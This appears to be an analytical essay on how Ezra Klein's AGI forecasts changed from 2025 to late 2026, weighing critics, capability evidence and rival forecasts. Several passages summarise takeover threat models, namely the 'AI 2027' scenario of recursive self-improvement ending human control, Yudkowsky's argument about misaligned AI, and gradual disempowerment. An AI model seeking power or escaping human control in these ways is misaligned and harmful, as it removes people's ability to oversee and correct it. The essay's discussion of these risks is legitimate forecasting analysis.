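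Cowen never asked how confident Klein was about the date, and Klein retracted nothing. Someone can expect AGI by 2028 and still want to keep an agency's staff until the technology works, because an agency is hard to rebuild. But the exchange does show that Klein treated the forecast as a reason to start planning and would not yet let the government rely on it for essential services.

### Marcus and Karpf object

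The day after the Buchanan episode, Gary Marcus replied with *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. Marcus, who had enjoyed his appearance on Klein's show in January 2023, wrote, "I miss the old Ezra," and saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years.

He listed four abilities that AGI needs and existing models lacked: reliably applying an abstract rule to new cases, however little they resemble the training data; reasoning reliably with abstractions; keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up; and understanding complicated sentences. As evidence that models lacked the first, he cited a test in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed to multiply numbers of around 20 digits, which a good calculator does without error. He had published the same list in a 2001 book, and he thought it very unlikely that problems nobody had solved in a quarter of a century would all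 be solved in three years.

The chance of solving all four problems within three years depends on whether they are really separate. By one rough rule, a problem that has gone unsolved for T years has a t / (T + t) chance of being solved in the next t years, which is one in nine for a problem that has been open for 24 years. The chance of solving all four is about one in 6,600 if they are independent, but still one in nine if a single advance would solve them all. The rule also doesn't account for the enormous growth in money and researchers since 2001, so "almost zero" was overconfident even if Marcus was right about what was missing.

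Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had left out most of the contrary evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had arrived late and disappointed people, xAI's Grok 3 was 15 times the size of Grok 2 but not impressively better, and industry figures such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella had suggested that returns from scaling were diminishing. Klein should have discussed this evidence, but it is mostly about making models larger. The insiders' new confidence owed a lot to training models to reason, so the evidence counts against the forecast less than Marcus implied. Marcus had a stronger case against Deep Research, an OpenAI tool for writing reports that used o3 and that Klein had praised. Colin Fraser, who tried to make it fail, told Marcus that it had failed every time he could verify the answer.

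When Klein spoke of a transformative technology arriving in two to three years, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility", and Marcus praised him for pushing back on Klein's certainty. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan meant uncertainty about what to do, not about timing. This was the only point from the email that Marcus printed. Klein was probably right, as Marcus accepted. Buchanan had also said, in a sentence that Marcus replaced with an ellipsis, that people need to understand a policy action before they take it. Klein's reading of Buchanan does not address the complaint about missing evidence.

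Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, objected to relying on insiders at all. He did not know whether Klein was right and acknowledged that Klein had sources he lacked. "I believe that they believe what they are telling him," Karpf wrote, but he thought insiders tend to be believers with professional reasons for optimism. His main worry was how convenient AGI would be, since it would come to the rescue just as Trump was dismantling the government and the climate was warming. He compared this to the backwards reasoning of venture capitalists, who assume that AGI is coming, work out that it will need vast amounts of energy, and conclude that a breakthrough in fusion must be on the way.

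That is a good reason to discount the confidence of someone who hopes AGI will save them, but it does not fit Klein very well, since he was mostly alarmed that nobody was prepared. It also gives no alternative date for AGI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cited the episode in arguing that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already affecting their citizens.

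### The forecasts in December 2026

Two to three years after the episode is March 2027 to March 2028, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. As of early December 2026, 21 months after the episode, the deadlines for the forecast Klein endorsed and for Marcus's denial have not passed, but there is much more evidence about both.

The best evidence for Klein comes from mathematics, where OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians were still struggling to follow the argument late that month, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*.

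Software has also advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that the length they could manage had been doubling every four months. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reports that a METR forecaster made predictions about software engineering in January 2026 and found them "much too conservative" within weeks.

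Wiblin also explained why this falls short of AGI. The tasks are clearly specified, and METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time. At that level, models always complete about a third of tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle third, so an employer could not hand over the whole job. Models also did much worse at messy work, such as running a real café and shop with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

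Mathematics may be the most favourable case. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, points out that a theorem is already an exact specification and that software can check the proof. In most work, somebody has to write the specification, which can take more work than the job itself. He says processor projects typically have about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer.

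The same doubt applies to AI research. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code. But coding is only one part of the research, as Wiblin pointed out, and it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. He thought AI might lag by many years on the messy, long-running parts of the work.

Klein's forecast therefore looks more plausible than it did in March 2025. AI is arguably already "something like" AGI in mathematics and well-specified programming, but no system can yet do almost any cognitive task a person can do. The evidence is similarly mixed for Anthropic's more precise forecast, which is due now. It required intellectual ability to match Nobel prizewinners "across most disciplines", which AI has shown most clearly in mathematics, and the ability to work for days or weeks like a highly capable employee, which the café experiment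 suggests it lacks.

Marcus has got one prediction wrong. In March 2025 he wrote that AI was a very long way from the originality of top scientists, and said of it replacing the best humans in a few years, "Not going to happen." Eighteen months later, AI solved a mathematics problem that had defeated the best humans. His forecast of an "almost zero chance" of AGI by March 2028 is still open, though it looks less reasonable than it did. He also expected some of his four problems to be solved within two or three years and others to take longer, which fits the uneven progress so far fairly well.

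Marcus remains unconvinced. After OpenAI released another large set of mathematical results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever" outside problems that software can check. He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he still thought language models might not become reliable fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars being invested in them.

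Gary Marcus's most precise test is a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage would pay $20,000 if he lost and Marcus only $2,000, so Brundage needed to be about 91 per cent confident to justify the bet on the money alone. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

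The Navier–Stokes result is relevant to two of the tasks: making a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery with little or no human involvement, and translating published proofs into a form that software can check, which AI must do for 20 out of 20 papers. The judges have not ruled on either. Brundage can lose two tasks and still win. The hardest to judge may be writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, because software can't check them.

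## August 2025 onward: his own use of the models and two rival forecasts

On 24 August 2025, less than six months after he endorsed the insiders' date for AGI, Klein published a Times column called "How ChatGPT Surprised Me". This time he began with his own use of the models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month, and most commentators thought it was a dud, perhaps even a sign that AI progress was stalling, but Klein was "filled with wonder and nerves".

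Klein had barely used GPT-3, and GPT-4 still felt "false and gimmicky" to him. He began to see flashes of insight with o3, and GPT-5 was the first model that felt to him like an assistant. He compared the progression to setting up thumbprint recognition on an iPhone, where each touch fills in more of the image until the last one completes it.

In 2023, Klein had wanted to see whether the jump to GPT-5 would be big. When the model came out, he agreed with the critics that it was only slightly more capable than the best earlier models, but he found that using it felt like a big advance. He thought GPT-5 was less of a shock because OpenAI had released so many models since GPT-4, including o3 only four months earlier.

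A modest gain in accuracy can change a person's habits, because an assistant that gets one answer in five wrong needs constant checking, while one that gets one in fifty wrong can save a lot of time. Klein's experience is good evidence that GPT-5 was useful to a busy writer who did not work for an AI company, but poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, because he chose the tasks and could usually judge the results himself. In December, for example, he sent ChatGPT a photograph of his desk, "an endless disaster zone", and found its advice on organising it "incredibly helpful", according to a machine transcript, StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025). That does not show whether a model could run a drug trial, or how many years the next improvement will take.

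### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Klein compared two longer-term forecasts published in April 2025. One, "AI 2027," is a step-by-step scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. Another Times columnist, Ross Douthat, had interviewed Kokotajlo in May for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

Klein thought the scenario depended largely on one assumption, that AI would become good at automating AI research in early 2026. In the story, this leads to recursive self-improvement so fast that humanity has lost control of its future by the end of 2027. Klein quoted a line about a collective of AIs for which "a century has passed" in six months.

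In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) explained the two main reasons to expect a slower loop. The first is that coding is only part of AI research. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instant, the research goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. More generally, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 90 per cent of the work to make the project ten times faster.

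The second reason is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at its old rate. The "AI 2027" team had left this out of their first model, and according to Wiblin, including it made their dates one to two years later. Even when they published the scenario whose schedule Klein doubted, they expected an AI that could outdo human coders to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

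Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the other forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean that AI will be unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own, and they think people can and should keep control of it as a tool.

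In arguing about speed, they separate the invention of a method from its use. In Narayanan's slides, researchers first invent something such as a language model, and then companies build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals try those products, and organisations and customs adapt last. Each stage proceeds at its own pace. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and Klein reported their view that the outside world would likewise put "a speed limit" on AI.

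They used the bar exam as an example. In March 2023 Klein had cited GPT-4's high score on it as evidence of how fast AI was improving. Now he countered that GPT-4 could not come close to acting as anyone's lawyer. As Narayanan put it, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." For AI to replace lawyers, people would also have to redesign how the law works.

The argument about institutions is strongest for fields such as law and medicine, where courts, regulators and patients have a say. It is weaker for AI research, because a company experimenting on its own computers needs hardly anyone's permission. The loop in "AI 2027" runs mostly inside such a company. A shortage of chips or the difficulty of the research could stall it, but slow adoption by hospitals would not. The two forecasts therefore partly address different questions, namely how fast AI improves inside a laboratory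 and how fast it spreads outside.

Klein also had some evidence that people were adopting AI without going through their institutions. He cited surveys in which two in three doctors consulted AI and about eight in ten programmers used it for coding. Lawyers more often reported using it on their own than through tools their firms had adopted. Klein was a bit shocked at how these tools were "worming their way into our lives" unofficially. This weakens the idea of a speed limit, though lawyers who ask a chatbot for advice still have to sign the brief themselves.

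Klein could not believe that AI would advance as fast as "AI 2027" predicted. But he thought it would probably surpass human coders within a decade, and he asked whether moving the scenario to 2035 or 2045 would change his mind. A later date would give people more time to prepare, but it would not show that they will keep control. The Oman Observer's shortened reprint, *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025), omits these remarks on timing but keeps his statement that he expected AI's capabilities to keep advancing, "though how far and how fast I don't pretend to know".

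He was "quite sceptical" that an AI could become superintelligent without making any obvious mistakes as it tried to gain power in the real world. If he is right, those mistakes would give people some warning. That is a reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it has little bearing on when somebody will build AGI.

### Had he retreated?

Many forecasters moved their dates later in the second half of 2025. At the start of 2025, those on the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031. By late January 2026, when Wiblin recorded his explanation, they expected it in November 2033.

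Wiblin's account bears on what Klein's informants had been seeing in early 2025. According to Wiblin, people in the industry had hoped that the training behind o1 and o3 would carry over to messier work, but it mostly didn't. The new models reasoned much better but still could not book a flight or organise an event.

The gains were also hard to repeat because they required so much computing power. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to go to 100 minutes for ordinary use. Training was inefficient too, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power one-millionth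 as efficiently as training models to predict the next word.

Wiblin was not very confident that this justified the gloom, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and had found something else to scale up each time. Patel (2026) reported in late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence very soon, in 2027, and put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil put that chance at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

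Klein's August column can look like part of the same retreat. In March he had said he thought the people expecting AGI in two to three years were right, which is hard to reconcile with his August position that he doesn't pretend to know how fast AI will advance. His remark about coders also suggests a retreat. Programming is a cognitive task, so AGI by early 2028 would almost certainly mean AI that programs as well as people do. If Klein still expected that in under three years, "within a decade" would be an oddly weak forecast.

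But the column also supports a narrower reading, in which he still expected AGI soon and doubted only the rapid loss of control. He said that even if capabilities keep advancing, "a rapid collapse of human control does not necessarily follow", and he retracted none of his earlier claims. He was also more impressed by GPT-5 than most commentators were, so if he was retreating, it was not because the new model disappointed him.

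The first reading better fits what Klein said about the date itself. He no longer sounded willing to vouch for 2028, but he did not replace it with a later year. He mentioned 2035 and 2045 only as hypotheticals.

### Yudkowsky and The Last Invention

In October Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for an episode called "How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?" Klein asked him why he thought misaligned AI was so likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently powerful AI gets what it most wants, which is "not us living happily ever after". This claim is conditional on such an AI existing, so someone could accept it whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2080.

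Klein gave his own view at more length on 19 December, on the podcast The Last Invention, when the host, Andy Mills, asked where he stood on "the big, bold claims being made around AGI". Klein said he believed society was at some kind of hinge. He did not know whether that meant a self-improving superintelligence that ended human self-determination, but he would not rule it out. He thought it was beyond argument that society had already begun to change fundamentally.

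He was firm that AI would keep improving. He said people could no longer seriously claim that it was vaporware, that it was modest, or "that it will stop here". He also expected some job losses unless AI failed completely, which he thought it would not. Yet he called its eventual capacity unknowable, because it might or might not solve the much harder problems its developers talked about. When asked directly about AGI, nine months after endorsing a date for it, he did not mention the date. That makes the first reading of the August column somewhat more likely.

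He did not believe "at the moment" in fast takeoff, in which an AI becomes recursively self-improving and remakes the world almost overnight. He thought the world has too much friction and the scenario relies on too many assumptions. He sounded rather like Narayanan and Kapoor when he said that people already know how to do many things better, such as building transmission lines for clean energy, but don't do them. He had never heard a very good explanation of how AI would solve that.

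He worried more that people would hand over control through many small decisions, each of them sensible. He said large parts of society might be out of human control after "20, 30, 40 years or less". He was describing how long people might take to give up control, not when AGI would arrive, and "or less" meant it could happen sooner than 20 years.

Klein therefore wanted governments to start with problems that already existed, above all whether children should have AI companions. If they could not manage that, he saw little point in imagining they would work out a policy for human extinction. He compared starting there to lifting hand weights before attempting a deadlifting record. In March he had been alarmed that nobody was preparing for AGI, but by December he thought visions of the far future could become a way of avoiding what people could do now.

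Klein acknowledged that his argument depended on the dangers building up slowly. A government that has learned to regulate chatbots will probably be better at regulating whatever comes next, but if takeoff is fast, the practice may come too late.

He also noticed that as people get used to chatbots, they find it harder to believe that AI could kill everybody, even though people who warn about AI predict that it will spread into every part of life. The same thing could be happening to him, because a chatbot that helps with a messy desk does not seem very menacing. He said he used the systems fairly often to get a feel for them.

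### Columns and episodes of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Klein interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about agents such as Claude Code. According to the published description of The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), their release was a new pivot point and there were "few signs" that the technology was close to a plateau, but it was not yet clear whether the models made their users meaningfully more productive. This repeats what Klein had said in December, with more evidence of continued progress. The show also listed an essay called "2026: This is AGI" among the works mentioned, which does not mean that Klein endorsed it.

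By 31 May he was writing about how to use AI for public ends. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) includes Claude's summary of his column "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". His proposals, none of which depends on when AGI arrives, were a publicly controlled model near the frontier, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, and guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems. He argued that the benefits would not come automatically, and gave the example of protein folding, which AI had learned to predict partly because the public had been paying for a databank of protein structures since the 1970s.

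In early October Klein interviewed another insider, David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after leading the team that wrote its safety documentation. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, found Robinson unusually credible because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the boosters and the doomsayers. After three years there, Robinson was no longer sure that the warnings of catastrophe were wrong. Marshall also suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing some of its assumptions. The same caution applies to the people who had called Klein in early 2025.

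Klein then heard the opposing view from Narayanan himself on 9 October. In the description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he asked whether AI was an "alien mind" or something more normal, and called "AI as Normal Technology" extremely influential. He did not say there which view he held.

He gave more of his own view in an 18 October column, "Would You Press This Button?" Pressing the button would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery, but something else would advance so far beyond people that they would barely understand their world. Fondacaro (2026) reports in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that Klein was inclined not to press it. His most vivid example was his father, a mathematician, who had seen OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Neither Fondacaro's account nor the summary of the May column includes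 a new date for AGI or a retraction of the old one.

Klein called the danger "gradual disempowerment", which is roughly what he had described on The Last Invention. Ten months earlier he had been talking about a process that might take decades, but now he could point to a field in which machines had already surpassed the people who had spent their lives in it.

Fondacaro replied that most people have never understood the things that govern their lives, and that they control MRI machines through licensing, regulation and liability without knowing the physics. Klein had anticipated this and answered that, until now, some human had always understood. The difference matters because a regulator who doesn't understand a scanner can ask somebody who does. Fondacaro's better evidence comes from Go, a board game in which AI surpassed the best players in 2016. A study of more than 5.8 million professional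 moves found that people made better decisions after superhuman AI arrived, and played more moves that nobody had tried before. People can evidently learn from a machine that beats them, but playing better Go has not given anyone more control over AI.
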